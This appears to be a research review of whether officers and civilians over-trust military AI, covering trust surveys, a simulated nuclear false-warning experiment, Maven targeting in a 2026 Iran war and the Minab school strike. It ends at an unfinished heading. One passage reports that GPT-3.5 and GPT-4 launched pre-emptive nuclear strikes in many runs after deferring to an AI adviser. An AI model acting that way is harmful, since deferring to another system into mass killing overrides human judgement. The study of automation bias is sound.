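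These effects are changes in an average rating, although Lushenko describes them as changes in the probability of trust. An effect of 0.11 is a little under half a point on the five-point scale, and does not mean that 11% more officers trusted the system.

The effects of the four features that separate A from B add up to 0.36, or about 1.4 points on the original scale. The highest level of civilian deaths alone lowered trust by 1.2 points. Adding the effects gives only a rough estimate, because full autonomy reduced trust more when the system carried out strikes.

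Lushenko followed the precision scale in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the American public. On that scale, moderate precision means the system is right 85% of the time, substantial means 90% and maximum means 99%. Officers' average trust at the three levels was 0.59, 0.62 and 0.70. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems without a human to hold accountable, and only the maximum level meets that standard.

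Officers trusted mixed systems, in which control can pass between human and machine, more than manual ones, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. The absence of any regulation lowered their trust. Average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with US regulation. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but this difference is not statistically significant.

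Neither the platform nor the other country using the technology had a clear effect. Some officers said they felt less confident if an adversary had the technology too, and one worried that China might have developed ways to counter it. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05.

Lushenko also reports that approval by Congress increases trust (+0.14), but this result is weaker than the others. Congressional approval was not one of the nine randomised features. Officers who favoured it reported more trust, which doesn't show that an actual vote in Congress would increase officers' trust. The estimate is also significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10).

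### Were the officers sceptical?

Officers' average ratings lean towards trust, so "conditional trust" would describe their answers better than Lushenko's conclusion that they remain sceptical of AI. Even fully autonomous systems scored 0.59 on the converted scale, where the midpoint is 0.5. Of the averages he quotes, only the one for systems with the most civilian deaths falls below the midpoint, at 0.47.

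The result for civilian deaths is also hard to interpret as trust. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But officers read in the descriptions how many civilians had died, which someone deciding whether to use a system can only estimate. Officers who gave low ratings may have disapproved of the outcome rather than doubted the system's reliability. Officers also weighed civilian deaths against military lives, and one officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

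The article's title refers to the "war room", where leaders decide strategy, but the scenario describes a technology that Army forces use in a war. *Trust but verify* presents the same data as evidence about teamwork between people and machines on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. He suggests that researchers who disagree should repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. In his own second experiment, officers' trust varied with the level of the decision, which gives some reason to run that survey.

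### Supporting a system without trusting it

In that experiment, run at the same colleges in the same month, Lushenko (2023) randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about an AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a version without those details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

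Compared with the fifth group, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic AI with machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic AI with human oversight. Of the four uses, officers supported tactical AI with machine oversight the most, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this use "minotaur warfare", after the mythical creature with a bull's head and a man's body, because a machine directs the human fighters.

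Kreps and her co-authors, including Lushenko, had already found this pattern among the American public and named it the "trust paradox". In October 2022 they surveyed 1,008 adults about AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. Participants rated their support and their trust separately. Support exceeded trust most clearly for police surveillance. Several beliefs helped to explain the gap:

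- Other people are using the technology, and those who do not will miss out.
- Later versions will be more trustworthy.
- The benefits outweigh the risks.
- The technology makes work more efficient.

With beliefs like these, an officer can support a system without fully trusting it and not contradict themselves. They might want the Army to adopt an unproven system in order to test and improve it. The gap between the averages also doesn't prove that anyone supports a system they distrust. If ten officers all rated their support at 5 and their trust at 4, average support would exceed average trust even though all ten trusted the system.

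Lushenko suggests another explanation, that officers feel obliged to endorse a form of warfare they have doubts about. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, he describes senior officers as "enculturated" to support systems they distrust, because their superiors call AI a game-changing technology. The two ratings can't show whether he is right. If he is, officers' private doubts may do little to stop a flawed system from entering service.

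Officers who fear falling behind seem to trust military AI more, though the fear may not cause the trust. Those who believed that other countries' use of AI compels the United States to adopt it too reported more trust. But in the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia had the technology made no detectable difference to their trust.

### Cadets, security practitioners and officers in other countries

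Younger personnel seem more tolerant of errors by AI. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with AI, including less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examined the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. Lushenko cites this work as evidence that service members oppose handing decisions entirely to machines and distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, warns in the podcast against deferring to young people because they grew up with computers. Their ease could reflect better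 understanding, or mean that they no longer notice problems that worried earlier generations.

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) studied decisions in an international crisis. The participants were US national security practitioners, according to the Cato Institute's summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg. The use of AI by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected their decisions. Decisions are closer to behaviour than trust ratings are, but an effect on decisions doesn't by itself show that people relied on AI too much.

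There is less evidence from other countries than Lushenko's article suggests. He cites a 2025 study of senior British officers as a sign that his findings about AI may hold across countries, but that study is about using science or technology to push people's physical or mental performance beyond normal human limits. For the study, published in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, Miron, Sattler and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about ethical principles for such augmentation, including informed consent and privacy. Their results can't show what British officers think of AI advice. Turunen and Keinonen's surveys of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 are more relevant, but they asked whether using AI in war is acceptable, not whether the students trust it.

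### Does stated trust predict reliance?

Detecting automation bias requires measuring how much people rely on a system, which a trust rating can't do. Officers gave systems with moderate precision an average trust rating of 0.59, but that rating doesn't show how often they would follow a system that is right 85% of the time, or whether they would notice when it was wrong.

Lushenko writes that his results contradict claims that service members uncritically defer to machines. The results show that officers have standards when they read a description at leisure. An officer with the same standards could still approve a bad recommendation under pressure. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

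People's stated trust in AI does not always match how they use it. In the aircraft task, West Point cadets and civilians reported almost the same trust in AI but differed widely in how often they followed its wrong advice.

That comparison isn't decisive, because a general attitude to AI may predict behaviour less well than trust in a particular system. But it is reason enough to observe what people do rather than rely on their trust ratings.

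Researchers can measure trust through behaviour instead of self-reports. Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, had 171 adults guess whether the last card in a sequence would be higher or lower than the one before it. Some received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, others from previous players, and a control group received none. The researchers recorded how often people's answers matched the suggestion and how quickly they responded.

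Trust also changes with use. Lushenko cites a 2020 review by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley, which found that people's initially high trust in AI declines as they see it make errors. Officers who rate a system from a description have seen none of its errors, so their answers may not predict how they will treat it once they have learned how often it raises false alarms.

Sparrow points out that even a suspicious operator needs the skill to check a machine. He says research on automation shows that some industries, such as airlines, handle this well because they train people to consider that their instruments may be wrong and to maintain the skills to check. Without that practice, telling an officer to verify the information before firing achieves little. Lushenko describes a War College exercise in which one group of students planned without AI, another used it to look for gaps in their plan,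 and a third used it from the start. When the groups compared their experiences, he says, it became clear that expertise was important for spotting the AI's bad answers.

### Why senior officers' attitudes still matter

Lushenko argues that these officers are worth studying because they influence other people. Senior officers oversee the testing and fielding of new systems. Politicians and commanders may order them to adopt AI, but the officers still have some freedom in how they develop it, train people to use it and fit it into operations. They also shape the culture of their units. Junior officers may feel freer to question the software's output if they see a commander do so, and may be discouraged if the commander treats doubts as a source of delay.

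In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko warns that users' distrust can also make a useful system disappointing, for instance because they take longer to approve targets. He recommends that the military align its doctrine and policies with officers' expectations, which should increase their trust.

Some of those expectations, such as high precision and a degree of human control, would make good requirements. But more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of Twente, makes this point in the podcast and argues that trust becomes dangerous when it becomes unquestioning. He thinks armed forces should teach people when to question an AI, much as they already teach them when to question an order.

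## Do people follow an AI missile warning that other evidence contradicts?

Some people follow the warning if the AI has been right before. In the one experiment that has tested this directly, about a third of participants launched a nuclear strike on the advice of an AI that had been reliable in four earlier crises, even though the intelligence they saw suggested little danger. Fewer than one in ten launched without the AI. The experiment was a small undergraduate project, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

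In the best-known real case, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet early-warning system reported five American intercontinental missiles. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Department of Defense body, the alert had the system's highest confidence level, and protocol required Petrov to report it up the chain of command at once. He judged it false and reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert.

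The Soviet system did not use machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) worries that a "future Petrov" with a more impressive system would be less likely to suspect an error. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keeping that authority with people protects against a false alarm only if they are still willing to doubt the warning.

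### A false warning in a simulated crisis

Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of the thesis on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each participant worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one they had 1 minute 45 seconds to do the following:

1. Read the scenario and its early-warning indicators, 25 in all. "No abnormalities" was a low-risk indicator, while a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications was a high-risk one.
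2. In two of the three conditions, read a risk assessment based on the same indicators. Participants believed that it came from a language model trained on military and nuclear security data, but Tao had written the results in advance.
3. Estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, from 0 to 100%.
4. Decide whether to launch a pre-emptive strike.

After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge their own accuracy and the AI's. In the fifth, the indicators looked low-risk, but the AI put the chance of a nuclear launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

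| Condition | The AI's record in the first four crises | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | None | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| **Reliable AI** | Roughly right every time | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| **AI that fails once** | One obvious false alarm | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

Tao's summary gives only percentages. The counts in brackets are the only ones that fit those percentages and a total of 113, and they also reproduce the reported p-value of 0.967 for the difference between the first and last rows.

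Eleven people in the group with the reliable AI launched. About three would have if the group had launched as often as the group without AI, so the main finding depends on roughly eight extra people. The difference is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 40 percentage points, and the difference would not have been significant if two fewer people in the AI group had launched.

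In a parallel test, now mainly of historical interest, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never launched in the fifth crisis when they had no AI adviser. After reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%.

### What the launch rate misses

Participants with the reliable AI also thought an attack was significantly more likely than those without it did, although both groups had the same indicators.

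These estimates predicted 89% of participants' launch decisions across the five crises. People tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%. The AI's figure of 67% was just above that threshold, so someone who adopted it would usually launch. Someone who thought the risk was 15% and averaged that with the AI's figure would arrive at 41% and usually hold back. The launch rate doesn't count people who raised their estimates because of the AI but stayed below the threshold, so it understates the AI's influence on what people believed. A false warning of 55% might have shifted opinions almost as much but caused far fewer launches.

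Unlike those in the aircraft task, participants did not record a decision before they saw the advice, so we can't tell which individuals the AI persuaded. We also can't tell whether those who followed it had skipped the indicators (the weak form of automation bias) or had read them and deferred to the AI anyway (the strong form). They had only about four seconds per indicator if each crisis had all 25. But nine in ten people without the AI held back under the same time limit, which suggests that the indicators were readable enough to reassure most people.

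### Why one visible failure matters

Some participants had seen the AI report a high risk in an earlier crisis that was plainly low-risk. They launched about as often as participants who had no AI, and the AI's warning did not significantly raise their estimates of the risk.

This condition helps explain the main result. If people obeyed any recommendation labelled as AI, or if seeing the number 67% was enough to raise their estimates, the AI should have swayed this group too. The effect depended on the AI's record, which supports Tao's hypothesis that it depends on trust.

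Tao recommends training operators in simulations that show them different ways a system can fail, but calls the evidence for this tentative. The experiment's groups were too small to establish that seeing a failure removes the whole effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the group that saw a failure and the group without AI runs from about −15 to +14 percentage points, so a moderate effect could remain.

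A more serious problem is that ignoring the AI was always the right choice in the fifth crisis, so someone who had learned to spot suspicious warnings would get the same result as someone who had decided never to listen to the AI again. The Australian cadets who stopped trusting image labels after the first mistake may have reacted like the second person. An operator who always ignored the AI would be safe from its false alarms but might dismiss a real attack. Tao could have distinguished the two reactions by adding a crisis in which the AI gave a correct warning that the indicators only weakly supported.

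The training failure was also very similar to the later one, since both were false alarms in a crisis that looked calm. Participants saw the training failure only minutes before the test. Operators might go years between a training exercise and a false alarm, and that alarm could have an entirely different cause from the one in training.

### When is it reasonable to believe the AI?

An adviser that has been right four times out of four deserves some weight, so not all of the increase in launches is necessarily bias. A short calculation with Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a belief on new evidence, shows how much weight might be reasonable. It requires some assumptions:

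- The AI's message is a simple warning that an attack is coming.
- The AI is as good at recognising an attack as at recognising that there is none.
- Before the first crisis, the participant has no idea how accurate the AI is and considers every level from 0 to 100% equally likely.
- The AI's warning is independent of the evidence that the participant has already considered.

Under the third assumption, the best estimate of the AI's accuracy is (times right + 1) ÷ (times tested + 2). That gives 5/6, or 83%, for the reliable AI and 4/6, or 67%, for the one that failed once. Bayes' rule then says:

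odds of attack after the warning = odds before it × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

The reliable AI's warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 5, and the other AI's warning multiplies them by 2. Suppose a participant puts the chance of attack at 10% based on the indicators alone, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reliable AI's warning raises the odds to 5 to 9, or 36%, and the other AI's warning raises them to 2 to 9, or 18%.

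| Chance of attack judged from the indicators | After a warning from the reliable AI | After a warning from the AI that failed once |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 21% | 10% |
| **10%** | 36% | 18% |
| **25%** | 63% | 40% |

A warning from the reliable AI should therefore raise a sensible participant's estimate of the risk, and by considerably more than the same warning from an AI with a failure on its record. But to reach the 61% at which people tended to launch, participants would have needed to put the risk at about 24% before the warning, which is high for a crisis in which the indicators looked reassuring. On these assumptions, most participants had good reason to raise their estimates but not to launch.

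The fourth assumption favors the AI, because its assessment used only indicators that participants had also read. Its warning could be evidence only that they might have misread the indicators, so people who trusted their own reading should have changed their judgments less than the table suggests. But most participants were not experts and had been led to believe that the model had specialist training, so they had some reason to think it could interpret the indicators better than they could.

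The calculation also addresses only what to believe, not whether to strike. Someone could accept an estimate of 63% and still be right to wait, because a pre-emptive nuclear strike on a country that was not about to attack would kill enormous numbers of people.

The starting estimate matters even more outside a crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack on a particular night is 1 in 10,000, and a system correctly classifies 99% of attacks and 99% of harmless events. A warning from that system would mean only about a 1% chance of attack.

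### Would the effect be larger or smaller in a real crisis?

Tao thinks either answer is possible. The participants differed from the people who handle real warnings, as 68% reported no significant relevant expertise, 7% knew about nuclear security and 9% had a military affiliation. The key result comes from a single scenario, the study did not compare the AI with a human adviser, and the thesis was unpublished when Tao summarised it.

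Real decision-makers would probably show less automation bias than the participants, for several reasons. People may rely on an AI to save effort, and they would presumably make more effort if millions of lives depended on the answer. Senior officials may also be more sceptical of AI or more willing to work through the evidence, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons.

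On the other hand, stress, complexity and time pressure make it harder to think independently, and a survey reproduces little of them. A real system might analyse thousands of indicators at once, too many for anyone to check by eye. Its operators might also have had months or years of good experience with it, rather than four rounds, and have stopped believing it could fail.

Experience is the most worrying of these factors, because a long record can mislead even a careful person. By the same formula, 100 correct results out of 100 would imply an accuracy of 99%, and a warning would raise a 10% chance of attack to 92%. That calculation is valid only if the record comes from similar conditions. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told Breaking Defense (2025) that a warning system might predict accurately in peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. By then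 its operators might have stopped paying attention. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones.

The Pentagon's plans make Tao's concern about complexity more pressing. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants software that combines satellite images, radar, live video and classified reports into "confidence-scored alerts". The unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Such an alert would resemble the 67% in the experiment, but an operator would have far more than 25 indicators to check.

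AI might also prevent some false alarms from reaching an operator. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other tools could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Such a tool might have stopped the false alarm that Petrov faced. Fewer false alarms would reduce the danger, but operators who see very few of them may be less inclined to question the next one. Tao's experiment measured only how people respond to a false alarm, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

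### Choices between launching and doing nothing

Petrov had to decide what to tell his superiors, not whether to launch, and they could have asked for more information. Tao's participants could only choose whether to strike, although Tao argues that a false warning could also do harm by leading a country to put its nuclear forces on alert. The other side might see this as preparation for an attack and put its own forces on alert, which would seem to confirm the original warning. The experiment can't detect this more gradual route to war because it gave participants only two options.

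The options people are given can change their decisions. According to Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, many people choose not to launch when that option is explicit, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing. Tao's participants had an explicit option not to launch, so the lack of one can't explain why 31.4% launched. If they had also been offered a "pause and verify" option, which Slovic and his co-authors want decision materials to include, some of the eleven who launched might have chosen it.

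### Later research

Researchers do not appear to have repeated the experiment with officers or officials. Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that researchers still lacked the evidence needed to assess AI's effect on nuclear stability. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper presented that June, argues that AI advice may push leaders towards aggression by creating an illusion of certainty, but its analysis is theoretical.

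Some studies have recruited more experienced people without testing how they respond to AI advice. For *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran randomised crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The games varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. In late 2021, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt used virtual reality to put students and Washington policy professionals through a nuclear attack warning, according to Princeton SGS, the university's science and security programme. A later Princeton SGS seminar announcement says the results cast doubt on whether a US president would decide rationally during an incoming strike. That supports Tao's point about stress, but the simulation had no AI adviser.

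A workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a think tank, came closer. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how former military advisers, analysts and technology developers played through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation, and the third also included automated warnings about bias. Participants tended to trust the AI when it supported their existing views and dismiss it when it did not. All the groups played the rounds in the same order, so practice could have affected the results, and the organisers intended the exercise to provoke reflection rather than measure an effect.

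If that pattern holds for real officers, a false warning would be most dangerous when they already expect an attack. The pattern fits Tao's result less well, because about a third of the group with the reliable AI launched after reading indicators that should have reassured them. Some of them may have found the indicators more alarming than Tao intended. The workshop participants also decided in groups, and they noticed that confident speakers often had more influence than the data. A group might catch a mistake that one person would miss, but confident speakers might also silence the only member who noticed it.

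*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst using AI had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons components. Military aircraft were in the air when someone discovered the error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says the case appears to be a textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that the CNN report does not explain how the analyst used the AI or how the mistake came to light. Without those details, Keating's reading is too confident. The analyst may have trusted a wrong answer that was easy to check, or may have had no practical way to check it.

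## How far do the results carry over to officers approving machine-nominated strikes?

The experiments are more useful for identifying the mistakes officers might make than for estimating how often they make them. Real targeting involves different people, tasks and settings, any of which could affect whether the results hold. Most of these differences would probably make officers rely on a machine more than participants did, though legal responsibility and professional skill might make them rely on it less.

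### Who nominates, checks and approves a target

In the US armed forces, approval is one step in a process that involves many people. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides targeting into six phases. Staff develop and prioritise targets in the second phase and work out which forces and weapons could attack them in the third, and a commander decides in the fourth.

According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, intelligence staff at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, compile a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. A "weaponeer" matches munitions to targets, and lawyers give advice that the commander can overrule. Planners then build the selected targets into a plan, and operations staff turn it into orders for aircraft up to two days ahead.

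*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that planned air strikes traditionally follow a 72-hour cycle. The target list closes 36 hours before the strikes, and staff keep a separate list of places that forces must not attack. Using an old copy of either list may cause civilian deaths.

Maven Smart System, a platform Palantir builds for the US military, speeds up much of this work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how AI models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark each one with a yellow box. Analysts are still responsible for checking these labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a marked target, compares the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack without leaving the program.

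The demonstrations show what the software allows, not who has the authority to use it that way. Talbert (2026) writes in *The Triage Trap* that the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who authorises the strike. Approving a machine-nominated target therefore usually involves at least two people. An analyst confirms the software's identification of the object in the yellow box, and a commander later accepts or rejects a finished proposal. The aircraft task resembles the analyst's job, while the Israeli experiments resemble the commander's.

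### How many targets, and how fast

The United States used Maven heavily in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that US forces used AI to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, and CENTCOM reported more than 11,000 after 29 days. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days.

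| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| **First 24 hours** | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| **First 96 hours** | 2,000 | 500 |
| **First 13 days** | About 6,000 | 460 |
| **First 29 days** | More than 11,000 | 380 |
| **38 days** | 13,000 | 340 |

These figures count strikes, so they don't show how long anyone spent deciding whether to approve one. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, and some of the targets had been in US databases for years. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, but he gives no number.

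Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* cites an Army goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That would allow 3.6 seconds per decision for one person, or 72 seconds if a team of 20 shared the work equally. Participants in the aircraft task had 7 or 10 seconds for their first look, so the experiments did not obviously allow more time than the Army's goal would.

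The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. She described an artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. His behaviour looks like automation bias, but he is one person, and the anecdote doesn't show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong.

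### The claim of 20-second approvals in Gaza

The best-known figure for approval time comes from the Israeli magazine *+972*'s April 2024 investigation of a system called Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers said the army had used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of them reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the magazine, the army knew about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

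The Israeli army rejects this account. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that it does not use AI to identify militants. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Neither side has published records that would settle the matter. The officers described what they did early in the war, particularly when the targets were junior militants, so their figure can't be generalised to every Israeli strike. The army described its rules, which people under pressure may not follow, and gave no review times. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) analyses the legal risks of Israel's reported use of such systems, but its case study relies on the reports and so doesn't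 independently confirm them.

Personnel in the Israeli experiments were less willing to approve strikes based on AI information, but this doesn't refute the claim either. An officer who is wary of a machine in a survey may still approve its targets quickly when commanders demand more targets. If the claim is true, officers had time in 20 seconds to check a target's sex but not whether he belonged to an armed group, and much of the blame falls on whoever decided that such a check was sufficient.

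### What went wrong at Minab

The best-documented failure of the Iran war only partly matches the error that the experiments measure. On the first day of the war, US missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November 2026, so most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

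Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The school had once been part of a military site, and US databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility years after walls had separated it from the base. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. The error came from a record that people had failed to update, not from the AI mistaking a school for a base.

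According to the same officials, some users expected Maven to flag stale records and contradictions, and apparently took the lack of a warning as reassurance. This is an omission error, which the aircraft task can't detect.

Cohen, however, reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed alerts about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, the commanders overrode the machine's warnings rather than trusting it too much. This account and the earlier one may both be true of different people or different software.

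The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Other contrary evidence was easy to find. Torpey notes that the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, and that a 2018 satellite image showed playground markings. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Defense Department's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the strike.

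### Can civilians stand in for officers?

Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying members of the public by arguing that the people who identify aircraft in practice are fairly junior. Their argument works better for an analyst confirming a label than for a commander approving a strike.

There is also more general evidence that elites and the public respond similarly to experiments. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the groups' decisions, and that many of the gaps in their political attitudes come from basic differences in who belongs to each group rather than from elites' expertise.

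Kertzer compares how groups respond to a change in a scenario. Two groups can respond alike and still start from very different levels. In the West Point study, for example, the AI label had no significant effect on either group, but civilians followed wrong AI advice about twice as often as cadets. A public sample might therefore correctly show whether an AI label matters but give a poor estimate of how many wrong targets officers would accept.

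Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared elites and the public directly in a study of nuclear threats. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) surveyed one sample of UK members of parliament (MPs) and two of the British public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Some read that an automated system would launch the attack, and others that people would control it. In another version, Russia made only an ambiguous threat.

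*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. MPs did not find the automated threat more believable on average, but they were nine points more willing to back down. Only the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

The two groups' reactions were broadly similar, but they differed over how the machine would behave, the part closest to automation bias. The survey covered just over 100 MPs, so this difference may be due to chance. If about 50 read each version, the margin of error on a simple comparison could be as large as 20 points, too wide to detect a 13-point effect reliably. The study also measured fear of an enemy's automated system, and no participant took advice from a machine.

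Officers differ from both groups in ways that could matter more than political status:

- **Training:** Officers may learn where a system fails and how to check it, but training can also teach trust. The Army had taught Patriot crews to rely on their system.
- **Rank:** A commander usually sees a proposal that staff have already prepared, and may be trusting the staff as much as the software. Senior officers also set higher standards for accuracy than younger cadets did in Lushenko's surveys.
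- **Combat experience:** Someone who has seen a strike kill civilians may look harder for signs of them. Someone who has come under fire may worry more about leaving a threat in place.
- **Self-selection:** People choose a military career, and some then seek out or avoid work with AI. If enthusiasts are more likely to end up in targeting posts, even a representative sample of officers would underestimate the trust in those posts.

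Researchers can match participants to officers by age, sex and education, which deals with the compositional differences that Kertzer found important. Matching can't reproduce years of practice, but experienced people made careless mistakes even before they had AI. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged.

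### Judging before or after seeing the machine's answer

In the aircraft task, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A Maven user often sees an object only after the software has marked it. Experiments in other fields suggest that seeing the machine's answer first increases agreement with it.

In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether the advice was right or wrong. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for a decision first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation straight away. Participants tended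 to dislike the designs that worked best.

On this point, the aircraft results probably understate how often officers would accept a wrong nomination. By how much is uncertain, because participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study made their own judgment first and still usually deferred to the robot. In the X-ray study, judging first also made people less likely to accept good advice.

Talbert proposes a compromise in which analysts see the AI's recommendation but not its confidence score until they have recorded a judgement. He argues for this design but offers no experimental evidence for it. Withholding the score might reduce the influence of a number like the 67% in Tao's missile-warning experiment, but analysts would still see the AI's recommendation before recording their judgement.

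Talbert is more concerned about what the software leaves out. If it shows a commander one building and filters out the alternatives, the commander can reject that building but can't compare it with the others. He calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a person sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. The triage trap could not occur in the aircraft task, because the researchers chose every aircraft and participants always had both possible answers available.

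### Frequent errors against rare ones

In the aircraft task, about half of the advice was wrong, and the robot's advice was random. A system in military use should be wrong much less often, although public data on error rates are scarce and disputed. Rare errors are harder to catch, because people who seldom find a mistake have less reason to keep looking.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found a similar effect in 2005 with a task modelled on baggage screening. People searched cluttered images for tools, and missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one but 30% when only one image in 100 did. An officer looking for the occasional bad nomination faces much the same problem, though officers can also draw on intelligence reports and colleagues.

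People can learn to distrust a system that often makes errors, as the Australian cadets did when they stopped relying on the image labels. Tao's participants gave the AI much more weight when it had been reliable in earlier crises. Both findings suggest that officers with a reliable system would accept more of its wrong nominations than participants did in experiments where the advice was poor.

Some of that extra reliance would be justified, because the system would be more accurate. But an officer who accepted every nomination would still approve all the remaining mistaken ones.

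### Ten trials against months of use

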